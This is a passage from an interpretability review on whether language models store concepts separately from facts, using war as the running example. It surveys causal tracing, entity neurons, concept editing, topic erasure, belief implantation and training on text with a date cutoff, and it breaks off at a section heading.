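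Distances between activations can also mislead. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided the average distance between sentences from two classes by the average distance within a class, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. They used the final layer of two models, with 100 sentences per class.

| Classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
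| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other speech | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that the separation collapses when a concept is ambiguous, which would make a probe less reliable on borderline wars. But the choice of texts may also explain the result. The hate speech and the other speech both came from tweets about the 2020 US election, so they shared a style and a subject, whereas Shakespeare and computer science differ in almost every respect. The high ratios may largely reflect differences in vocabulary and style.

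A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out a useful probe either. Suppose activations have 2,880 numbers, as in GPT-OSS-20B, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the averages for wars and riots differ by 4 in one number and match in the rest. The typical distance between two texts about wars is then √5760, or 75.9, and the typical distance between a text about a war and one about a riot is √5776, or 76.0. The ratio is 1.001, but a probe that uses only the one informative number would classify about 98% of the texts correctly.

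## How models store and retrieve particular facts

A probe reads activations, so it can't show where a model's weights store the date of the Crimean War, or how the model gets from the war's name to the date. Researchers who study this usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Crimean War, ended in, 1856). The prompt "The Crimean War ended in" gives the model the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. This format alone doesn't separate facts from concepts, because a definition such as (war, has, sides) fits it equally well.

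### From the name to the date

On the usual account, a model completes this prompt in three stages:

1. In early layers, it combines the tokens of the name into a representation of one particular war.
2. In middle layers, the MLPs add information about that war, such as its date and the countries that fought in it. They do this at the last token of the name.
3. In later layers, attention carries the date to the last token of the prompt, where the model outputs "1856".

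A token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of the name "Crimean War" can't reflect the words "ended in" that follow it. The model therefore adds facts there that the rest of the prompt may not require. The last token of a war's name is often "War", so facts about the Crimean War accumulate on the same word that expresses the general concept. A probe that reads the activation at that token gets the concept and the facts together.

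This account comes largely from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who used a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs a model three times on the same prompt:

- **Clean run:** the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
- **Corrupted run:** they add random noise to the tokens of the name, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
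- **Restored run:** they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of an activation is the probability in the restored run minus that in the corrupted run. For example, if the probability of "1856" is 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run, the total effect is 55 percentage points. The indirect effect is 30 points, so restoring that one activation recovers more than half of the probability lost to the noise.

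Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. The MLPs mattered most at that token, where restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention's output only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

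Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLPs by restoring activations at the name while keeping the MLP outputs there corrupted. Restoring an activation from one of the lowest layers then had little effect, so its usual effect must depend on the MLPs above it. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact.

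Later work has kept the outline and changed some details. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) shows that attention does more than copy the most prominent fact in the last stage. When the right answer ranked first among all tokens in attention's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the activation at the name. Attention must therefore select the end date from everything else the model has recalled about the war. The paper also supports the second stage, because replacing the activations at the name with ones from earlier layers cut successful extractions by up to half. Beckmann and Queloz note that attention heads can also recall some facts themselves, so the MLPs are not the only store.

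### Concepts as features, facts as links

Beckmann and Queloz propose that concepts are features and facts are learned links between them. They describe an idealised MLP that combines the features "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a feature for the bridge. If that feature is active enough, the MLP's weights activate others, such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". The weight connecting the bridge feature to "opened in 1937" stores the fact that the bridge opened that year. In real models, features are spread over many neurons, so the link is a pattern of weights rather than a single weight.

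A similar toy for war might contain these links:

| Active feature | Feature it activates | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| war | has at least two sides | 1.0 |
| war | causes refugees | 0.8 |
| Crimean War | war | 1.0 |
| Crimean War | ended in 1856 | 0.9 |

In the toy model, "wars have sides" is a link of the same form as the link to 1856. Beckmann and Queloz likewise hold that an MLP recalls "mammal" and "furriness" from "cat" in the same way that it recalls facts. They call the links to "mammal" and "furriness" conceptual because of their content, and they set aside the dispute over whether conceptual and factual links can be sharply separated. The dispute matters for their example because hairless cats exist and "cats are furry" is a generic claim.

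"Wars have sides" may also affect which inputs activate the "war" feature. Suppose "organised sides" and "violence" each contribute 1, and "war" becomes active only when the total exceeds 1.5. The story of Norvia and Tesk would then activate it, but a riot or a football match wouldn't. The model would use the incoming weights to classify new cases and the outgoing ones to draw inferences, and damage could affect either. If the model lost the outgoing link to "has at least two sides", it could still recognise an invented war but not infer from this that it has two sides. If it lost the incoming weights instead, it would fail to recognise the invented war but could still classify the Crimean War, which has its own link to "war".

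The distinction between features and links differs from the one between concepts and facts, because "Crimean War" is a feature but represents an instance, and much of what a person knows about war in general would be links. A better way to divide the toy model is to separate links that start from "war" from links that start from a particular war. Even this division could fail in a real model, which might have learned a direct link from "Crimean War" to "has at least two sides". Ablating the "war" feature would help to show whether such a link exists. If it does, the model could still output that the Crimean War had at least two sides, but not that an invented war did.

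*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia with labelled mentions of people, places and other entities. The models answered only 7.4% of a set of factual questions correctly, but 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. They also learned facts better from passages that named the entity explicitly. Only passages about the Crimean War can teach a model when that war ended, whereas a passage about any war can strengthen the link from "war" to "causes refugees". Concept knowledge might therefore survive damage better just because it appears more often in training. A fair comparison needs facts that are also very common, such as the end of the Second World War in 1945.

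### Neurons for particular entities

If an instance has its own feature, a researcher may be able to find that feature and block retrieval of the facts that depend on it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that act as such features. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person.

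For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They rescaled the activations using 399 general prompts, so that a value of 0 is average for that neuron and 1 is one standard deviation above average. They then gave each neuron the score

(average activation)² / standard deviation across prompts.

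A neuron with activations of 9 and 11 on two prompts has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. A neuron with activations of 0 and 20 has the same average but a standard deviation of 10, so it scores 10. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

In one of two tests, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In all, 131 of the 200 cells passed this test. Multiplying by a negative number not only silences a cell but also pushes the model away from what the cell normally contributes, so the result is weaker evidence that the model needs the cell than a similar drop from setting the activation to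 zero would be.

In the second test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average activation for an entity, and then switched on one neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could already answer with the real name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable. The model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly with the right entity's neuron and 1.8% with another entity's. Switching on one neuron nearly always worked as well as switching on five. But the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, so the result looks somewhat better than it would with a fixed strength.

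An entity's cell mostly stayed the same when its name was written differently. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The version of the model trained further to follow instructions had the same top cell as the original for 190 of the 200 entities.

Fame doesn't obviously explain which 69 entities failed. George Washington, Muhammad Ali, Italy and California failed, while the wrestler Chris Jericho and the city of Turin passed. Some of the failures have titles that are also ordinary words, such as "It", "Power" and "Saw". The only candidates outside the early layers were for "Power" and "Saw". Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss entities that the model represents with several neurons, and that using only two prompts per entity may make some results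 unstable.

The effects were much weaker in models from other developers:

| Model | Cells that passed the first test, out of 200 | Of those, entities that passed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

None of the 200 entities is a war, and the method may not separate one war from another. It reads activations at the end of a name, and some entities whose names end with the same word have the same top cell: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The method might therefore find one cell for the Crimean War, the Boer War and the Korean War. That cell could represent the concept of war or only the token "War". Testing it on a description of an invented war that does not use the word would help to tell which.

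The study also leaves open what a model can still retrieve about an entity after losing access to some facts about it. If a researcher suppressed a cell for the Crimean War, the model might be unable to recall that the war ended in 1856 but still classify it as a war. This would be evidence that the model retrieves the two pieces of information through at least partly separate routes.

### One fact in several formats

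Yona and colleagues' results suggest that many facts about an entity share a point of access. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found less sharing across several kinds of question about the same fact. They asked about each of 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. The facts came from five relations, such as countries and their capitals or musicians and their instruments.

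The first experiment followed two OLMo models through training. If a model keeps one copy of a fact for every format, then a fact it can produce in one format should be available in any other format it has learned. For example, if a model can complete "The capital of France is" from checkpoint 20 and has learned multiple choice by checkpoint 30, it should be able to pick Paris in a multiple-choice question by then. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format in the smaller model and for 50.3% in the larger one. The test may be too strict, because a model counted as having learned a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. Some of the failures may therefore be facts that the model became able to retrieve in the new format slightly later.

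The second experiment looked for a small set of neurons and attention heads for each fact in each format. A set had to meet three conditions:

- Removing it makes the model worse at that fact in that format.
- Copying its activations into a prompt without the subject's name restores the answer.
- Neither change affects other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.

Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in all four models they examined. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% elsewhere.

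The models depended less on any one set when they reasoned in writing before answering. When Gemma-2-9B answered questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the set for the question's format cut its accuracy by 20% to 72% if it answered directly, but by 12% to 30% if it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. The model therefore seems to retrieve a fact in several ways when it reasons.

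### Facts a model has encoded but can't recall

A model may also store a fact that it fails to produce when asked any ordinary question about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks after reading the passage that precedes it in the original article. They call it known only if the model answers all four of their questions about it without such a passage. Two of the questions follow the order in which the article states the fact (for example, "When did the Crimean War end?"), and two reverse it ("Which war ended in 1856?").

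The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Part of this gap comes from how encoding and recall are defined. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time and answer all four questions correctly 66% of the time. Answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

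Other results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when it was reversed, but the models did no worse on reverse questions in multiple choice, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. With extra reasoning before answering, models also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they already store.

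### What follows for concepts and facts

A model may answer "When did the Crimean War end?" incorrectly and still store the date. After an intervention, a researcher should also ask which war ended in 1856, offer several dates to choose from, give the model the opening of an encyclopedia article to continue, and let it reason before answering. If the model gets the fact right in any of these tests, the intervention may have blocked one way of retrieving the fact without removing it.

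Elhelo and colleagues' findings are also evidence against a clean split between stored concepts and stored facts. If a model uses different neurons for the capital of France in an open question and in a true-or-false question, it doesn't seem to store even that one fact in a single place. The format of a question might then matter more to how a model organises its knowledge than whether the question is about a concept or a fact.

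Two kinds of knowledge can be separate even if neither is stored in a single place. A model could have six sets of neurons for the date of the Crimean War and six others for classifying conflicts. The two kinds would still be separate if damaging any of the first six didn't affect the model's ability to classify conflicts.

The results are also compatible with a shared store for each fact. Elhelo and colleagues' search penalised any set of neurons whose removal affected the same fact in other formats, so it would tend to exclude neurons that all the formats share. The activations they copied could also contain information that the model had already retrieved from a shared store in an earlier layer. They caution that a set which restores an answer may not contain the whole fact. If there is a shared store, the model retrieves a fact from one place and then uses a separate route for each kind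 of answer, which would fit the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B.

The reply leaves a practical problem. Tests of concepts often ask for a judgement ("Was this a war?"), while tests of facts ask for a date or a name. An ablation that harms one and spares the other might have damaged a format. To rule this out, a researcher can ask about both kinds of knowledge in both formats:

| | True or false | Open question |
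|---|---|---|
| **Concept** | The fighting between Norvia and Tesk was a war. | What kind of event was the fighting between Norvia and Tesk? |
| **Fact** | The Crimean War ended in 1856. | When did the Crimean War end? |

Damage confined to one row would suggest that the model separates concepts from facts, while damage confined to one column would suggest that it separates formats. Elhelo and colleagues' experiments don't show which to expect, because they cover only facts about particular countries, landmarks, companies and people.

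## Changing, removing or withholding one kind of knowledge

If a model stores the concept of war separately from facts about wars, researchers should be able to damage one without affecting the other. They can test this by changing a trained model's activations or weights, or by training a new model on text that lacks some of the facts.

### Deleting a direction

The simplest intervention deletes a direction *w* from an activation *h*. If *w* has length 1, this leaves *h* − (*w·h*)*w*, which has no component along *w*. A linear probe that uses *w* then gives every text the same score.

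The toy probes for war show why the choice of direction matters. Each direction has three components, which stand for fighting, military vocabulary and historical style. The good probe had the direction (1, 0, 0), while the one built from badly chosen comparison texts had (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which gives vocabulary and style each twice the weight of fighting.

| Text | Before | After deleting (1, 0, 0) | After deleting (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
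|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean War | (2, 4, 5) | (0, 4, 5) | (−0.22, −0.44, 0.56) |
| Invented war in plain words | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1.56, 0.11, −0.89) |

Deleting the good direction removes only the fighting from both texts. Deleting the bad one removes nearly everything about the Crimean War but leaves 78% of the fighting in the invented war. A model that uses the first number to recognise wars would then miss the Crimean War but still recognise the invented one. The researcher might conclude that the model recognises famous and invented wars in different ways, even though it uses the same number for both.

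Later layers can write the deleted information back into the activation, so researchers often delete a direction at many layers. They can make the deletion permanent by removing the direction from the weights. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) did this with one of the methods they compared in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. As a control, researchers should delete other directions along which the activations vary about as much, because any large change might lower accuracy.

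### The two results needed for war

Two results would together make a double dissociation:

- After the researcher deletes the war direction, the model can't tell invented wars from invented riots and football matches, but it still gives the dates of real wars.
- After she suppresses what the model has stored about particular wars, it can't give the dates, but it still sorts the invented cases.

Deleting the war direction might prevent the model from recognising the name in a question such as "When did the Crimean War end?", because the name contains the word "War". The researcher should therefore also ask for the dates of conflicts whose names lack the word, such as the Boxer Rebellion, and of other events, such as the Great Exhibition. If the model loses only the dates of events with "War" in their names, the deletion has probably damaged its ability to recognise those names rather than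 the stored dates.

With no such study of war, the nearest evidence comes from experiments that rewrite definitions, erase topics or suppress knowledge of an event.

### Rewriting a definition

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced ConceptEdit, which they believe is the first benchmark for editing concepts in language models. It contains 452 concepts and 8,767 instances, mostly from DBpedia, a public database that arranges things in a tree of classes.

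Each edit gives one concept the definition of another. For example, an edit might make a model complete "The definition of publisher is" with "very tall building", the definition of a skyscraper. The researchers then ask the model whether an instance of the original concept is still a publisher, such as Victoria University Press. A model that applied the new definition would answer no.

Wang and colleagues tested four editing methods:

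- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on the new definition.
- **ROME** changes one MLP matrix so that the concept's name leads to the new definition.
- **MEMIT** spreads a similar change over several layers.
- **Prompting** puts the new definition in the prompt and leaves the weights alone.

They measured how many tokens of the new definition the model predicted correctly. They also measured "instance change", the share of instances the model stopped assigning to the concept minus the share it newly assigned. The table shows the results for two of their four models when the old and new definitions came from the same broad class.

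| Method | Mistral-7B: new definition | Mistral-7B: instance change | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat: new definition | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat: instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 96% | 11% | 92% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 95% | 17% | 91% | 31% |
| Prompting | 90% | 0.4% | 89% | 4% |

Fine-tuning taught Mistral-7B every token of the new definitions without changing its judgements about instances, while ROME changed about a third of LLaMA-2's judgements. Definitions from a more distant class gave similar results. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed no consistent pattern. When prompted with the wrong definition, GPT-J accepted more instances than before (an instance change of −18%).

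A score of 100% doesn't mean that Mistral-7B would write out the new definition every time, because the test supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. A model writing freely builds on its own words and can drift. Wang and colleagues therefore had LLaMA-2 write its definitions in full and asked GPT-4 to compare them with the old and new ones. After fine-tuning, 366 definitions were closer to the new version and 71 to the old one. Of the methods tested, fine-tuning changed LLaMA-2's written definitions most successfully but changed the fewest of the model's judgements about instances.

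### Separate knowledge or a recited sentence?

These results might mean that a model stores a concept apart from its instances, so an edit can change the concept alone. Or the edit might have changed only a sentence the model recites when asked for a definition, without changing whatever it uses to classify cases. We would then learn little about concepts from the experiment.

Two findings suggest that the edits changed a sentence the model recites rather than its concept. Mancoridis and colleagues found that unedited models misclassified more than a quarter of the examples of concepts they had just defined correctly, so a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. The effect of the edits also depended partly on wording. When Wang and colleagues rephrased the request for a definition, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's score fell from 100% to 76%.

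ROME's effect on LLaMA-2 is harder to explain as a change to one sentence, but it may not show that the model applied the new definition. ROME changes what the model computes at the concept's name, and the question about instances contains that name. An edit that disrupted how the model processes "publisher" could make it answer "no" without making it believe that publishers are tall buildings. The researchers could have checked this by asking the model whether the Empire State Building is a publisher.

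Even a perfect edit might change a word and leave the concept intact. Someone who learned that "publisher" now means "very tall building" would use the word differently, but she would still know just as much about companies that print books.

Invented cases would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a researcher redefines "war" as "a formal dance" and then asks three questions:

| Question | The definition controls every judgement | It controls only new cases | The model only recites it |
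|---|---|---|---|
| Was the Crimean War a war? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norvia and Tesk shelled each other for a year. Was this a war? | No | No | Yes |
| Norvia and Tesk held a formal dance. Was this a war? | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle pattern would be the best evidence that the model stores its classification of known wars separately from whatever it uses to classify new ones. Wang and colleagues asked only about known instances, so their results don't distinguish the middle pattern from the one on the right.

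They also used causal tracing, which adds noise and then restores activations, to look for differences in where LLaMA-2 processes definitions and instances. When the model had to classify an instance of "publisher", MLPs mattered most at the instance's name. When it had to define "publisher", both MLPs and attention mattered at the concept's name. Concepts and instances might therefore depend on different parts of the model, but the prompts also required different kinds of answer, since naming a category takes a word or two and a definition takes a whole phrase.

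*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) cautions that installing a description, using it in judgements and revising related knowledge are different achievements. It describes RelEdit (2025), a successor to ConceptEdit that also tests reasoning about related concepts and instances. In RelEdit, a method that keeps edits in a memory and supplies them in the prompt had an advantage over other editing methods. That result is useful for updating a model but reveals little about how the weights store concepts, because the new information stays outside the weights.

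*TAXI* (2024) approaches the same problem by changing the category of an instance. For example, it edits a model so that a pitbull is a type of cat, then tests whether the model gives pitbulls the properties of cats. The most informative properties are those that cats and dogs don't share. For war, a researcher could make the Crimean War a type of festival, then ask whether it had visitors or casualties and when it ended. If the model describes visitors and music but still answers "1856", the edit has changed what the model infers from the category without changing the date.

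### Editing many concepts in a row

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, repeatedly applied ROME to LLaMA-2 7B, using definitions from ConceptEdit. They tested the model only after the last edit, so it had to retain all the earlier ones. They also tried their own method, PRUNE, which limits the damage from accumulated edits.

| Edits | Method | New definitions retained | Instance change | Reasoning score |
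|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ROME | 49% | 25% | 75 |
| 100 | ROME | 28% | 10% | 12 |
| 200 | ROME | 10% | −9% | 0 |
| 20 | ROME with PRUNE | 76% | 25% | 89 |
| 100 | ROME with PRUNE | 46% | 20% | 91 |
| 200 | ROME with PRUNE | 36% | 32% | 73 |

Ma and colleagues explain the damage using the condition number of the matrix that ROME edits. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its condition number is the largest of these amounts divided by the smallest. A matrix that stretches by at most 6 and at least 2, for example, has a condition number of 3. When the number is high, a further edit can disturb more of what the matrix stores. Repeated edits raised the condition number, mostly by adding very large stretches, which PRUNE shrinks.

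Ma and colleagues interpret the low instance change as a sign that ROME alters definitions but not the link between concepts and instances. The figures only weakly support this. After 200 edits with ROME alone, the model retained only a tenth of the new definitions and scored 0 on reasoning, so its answers about instances reveal little about what it stores. With PRUNE added, it retained 36% of the definitions and its instance change was 32%, which hardly suggests that definitions changed while instances stayed the same.

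Performance fell faster when Ma and colleagues edited concepts than when they edited facts, and they conclude that concepts are more abstract and harder to edit. Length could also explain the difference, because a definition usually has more tokens than the answer to a factual question. A fairer comparison would use facts with long answers, such as the terms of a peace treaty.

### Erasing a topic from the weights

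Other researchers try to remove a concept altogether. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, developed a method called PISCES that edits the weights of the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP output = *a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + … + *aₙvₙ*

The text determines each *a*, while the vectors *v* are part of the weights. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break these vectors into features. It selects features that promote or suppress words related to the target, such as "wand" for Harry Potter, and replaces their contribution with a negative one. This removes support for the topic and also pushes the model away from it.

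Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 topics, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and the Republic of Ireland. They asked the model 50 open questions about each, and also tested it on similar topics and on general knowledge. The scores below are percentages of the model's score before erasure.

| Model | Erased topic | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased topic after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
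| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 84 | 97 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 88 | 99 | 65 |

These scores show that the model lost access to facts about a topic, but not whether it lost a concept in the sense used here. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count any recognisable group of features, examples or words with a common property as a concept. That includes kinds of things, such as guns, but also single instances, such as Ireland and the Harry Potter series. Their questions test whether the model gives correct information about the topic, not whether it can sort new cases. A model that can't answer questions about guns might still recognise from a description that an unfamiliar object is a gun.

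The retraining results suggest that the erasure also leaves some of the facts in place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the erased models on text about the topic, with passages that answered their questions removed. Llama's score rose from 8% to 65% of its original level. The model presumably couldn't have learned most of those answers from the new text, so at least some must have remained in its weights. If training on general descriptions of war restored the date of the Crimean War, the erasure would have prevented the model from recalling the date without deleting it. This would also suggest that the model recalls facts about particular wars partly through its general representation of war.

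The erasure worked best for topics such as golf and baseball, where the sparse autoencoder had clear features for the topic itself. It worked less well for uranium, which lacked such features. A feature for sports in general doesn't count as a baseball feature, and removing it would affect the model's knowledge of many other games. To erase the concept of war, a researcher would likewise need features for war itself rather than for history or the Second World War.

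Suslik and colleagues argue that such methods fail partly because they ignore the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. Their method, EMBER, describes each embedding as a sum of shared features and subtracts the part that comes from the target's features:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the target features, each multiplied by its strength)

If the embedding of "Normandy" contained 3 units of a Second World War feature and 2 units of a feature for French places, EMBER with δ = 1 would remove the 3 units and leave the 2. Deleting the war feature's direction instead could also remove some of the French feature if the two pointed in similar directions.

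EMBER edits at most 0.14% of a model's vocabulary for each topic. Adding it to one existing kind of MLP edit reduced Llama's accuracy after retraining to 35% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy with earlier methods was 70% to 76%. Accuracy again depended on the question format. With the MLP edit alone, the model correctly answered 11% of open questions about the erased topics but 44% of multiple-choice questions.

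The Second World War is one of Suslik and colleagues' 18 topics, so their method could help produce the second of the two results needed for war. A researcher could erase a model's knowledge of that war, then test the model on other wars and on Norvia and Tesk. If it still sorted the invented cases correctly, that ability wouldn't depend on the erased facts. Suslik and colleagues measured knowledge of similar topics, but they didn't test whether models could sort new cases, and their averages combine wars with drugs and fantasy novels.

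### Suppressing knowledge of an event

In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) asked whether a model that imitates a community's posts has learned how that community responds to news or is repeating its past reactions. They removed the model's access to particular events and looked at what general behaviour remained. Two of the events were from Russia's war in Ukraine: the killing of civilians in Bucha and the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol.

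They worked in four steps:

1. They made the model imitate Russian or Ukrainian military bloggers, either with instructions in the prompt or by training it on posts from before the event.
2. They found the attention heads whose outputs were most similar to a vector for the event, and weakened those heads while the model ran.
3. They checked the model's ignorance with fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions and attempts to recover the information by rewording.
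4. They gave it an anonymous report, such as one about alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town, and classified its response.

A response might call the report staged or point to physical evidence. Gerard and colleagues compared the mix of responses with the mix in the community's real posts, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for completely different ones. The table gives averages across all their events, some of which concern American politics.

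| Model | Difference from the real community |
|---|---|
| Imitates the community, knows the event | 0.08 |
| Trained on the community's posts, event suppressed | 0.11 |
| Prompted to imitate the community, event suppressed | 0.13 |
| Imitates the opposing community, event suppressed | 0.30 |
| Imitates nobody, event suppressed | 0.44 |

Suppressing the event hardly changed how well the models imitated a community, so this general behaviour doesn't seem to depend on facts about the event. But the behaviour is different from the concept of war, since a model can dispute a news report without being able to tell a war from a riot. The models also kept what they had learned about other events, and Gerard and colleagues can't guarantee that they removed every trace of the suppressed events.

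The design would suit the question about war if its final step were changed. A researcher could suppress a model's knowledge of the Crimean War, check that it can't name the war's dates or commanders, and then ask it to classify a description of the fighting that contains no names. If the model still called it a war, it wouldn't need its stored facts about the Crimean War to classify it. But the model could be comparing the description with another war it knows, such as the Boer War, so the result would fit a theory that concepts are stored as examples as well as a theory that they are stored as definitions.

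### Implanting a war that never happened

A researcher can add knowledge of a fictional war to a model instead of removing knowledge of a real one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared putting a false claim in the prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on many artificial documents that present the claim as true. Training on these documents was the most successful way to make models treat the claim as true.

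The 24 claims ranged from a false law of gravity to plausible events that never happened. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To see whether a model used this claim, researchers asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models with the claim in their prompt or training documents often used it in such estimates, but models with directly edited weights mostly didn't.

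The two successful methods gave different results when another model argued against a claim. Models that had read the claim in their prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents usually kept it. A version of Qwen3-32B trained this way still recommended 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and these usually classified the implanted claims as true. They then implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model and trained new probes to tell them apart. The new probes identified most of the false claims not used in training, but missed several about plausible events. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were also easier to dislodge.

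This makes a fictional war a promising test case. The documents could report that Norvia invaded Tesk in 1987, that General Orlan captured Quell and that the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1989, without ever using the word "war". The researcher would know exactly how often the model had been trained on each fact, which is impossible for the Crimean War. She could then ask the model whether the invasion was a war, erase these facts and test whether it could still tell which other invented cases were wars.

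The reverse experiment would implant a false claim about wars in general, such as "every war has exactly three sides". Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a model would believe this less firmly than the claim that Norvia and Tesk fought a war. The reason may be plausibility rather than a difference between concepts and facts, since the three-sided rule contradicts most of what a model has read about wars, while a war between two unknown countries contradicts almost nothing. A better comparison would pair the rule with an implausible claim about a particular war, such as "the Second World War ended in 1962".

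### Training on old text

Erasure may always leave traces, so a cleaner approach is to keep the facts out of the training text. Ranke-4B and Talkie are language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. A model trained on text up to 1913 can't have learned about either World War. A researcher could describe the trenches of 1916 to such a model under invented names and ask whether this was a war. If it answered as well as a modern model of the same size, that judgement would not require knowledge of twentieth-century wars.

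The same model would still have read about Napoleon, the Crimean War and the American Civil War. It could classify the trenches by comparing them with the siege of Sevastopol, so a cutoff separates the concept from only some facts about war. A cutoff also can't remove earlier wars while keeping later ones. Training only on text written after some starting date would not produce a model that knows about the Korean War but has never encountered Napoleon, because later authors still write about him.

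A cutoff can change the concept as well. Text from before 1914 doesn't mention the Cold War or the war on drugs, so a model trained on it may learn a narrower concept of war. If the model didn't classify a conflict without open battles as a war, the researcher couldn't tell whether it lacked a fact or had learned a slightly different concept. Comparing models on clear cases of war would be safer.

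Filtering training text by subject would allow a better-controlled experiment. A researcher could train one model without text about half of history's wars, and a second without text about the other half. The models would then be like the two students who studied different wars. If they agreed about new cases, their agreement would be good evidence of concept knowledge as defined here. Gottesman and colleagues labelled mentions of entities in a copy of Wikipedia, and those labels could help identify the passages to remove.

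Removing all text about particular wars from the training data would be a more severe test, leaving only general statements, such as dictionary entries, and perhaps fiction. A model that still sorted conflicts well would be like the woman who learned about war from a teacher. But failure would be hard to interpret, because the filter would also have removed most of the text in which people use the word. To check for this, the researcher could train another model on data with the same amount of text containing the word "war" removed at random.

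### Keeping facts in a database

Limited Memory Language Models keep facts in an external database, which they consult as they generate text. Such a model can look up the year to complete "The Crimean War ended in". A researcher can remove the database and test what the model can still do. If it can no longer give dates but still sorts Norvia and Tesk correctly, she has the second of the two results without searching for neurons.

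That result would show that a model can be built to store the two kinds of knowledge separately, but not that an ordinary model does so. The designers must also choose what goes into the database, which could hold general claims about war as easily as dates. The model's weights might still contain some of the facts in the database.

The other result would require damaging the concept while the lookups still work. This may be difficult because the model has to form a query before it can retrieve anything. A model that no longer represents wars as things that end might not query the database for a war's end date, even though the date is still there. The researcher should therefore also supply the correct query. If the model gives the right year only then, it can no longer form the query but can still use the fact.

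### How concepts form during training

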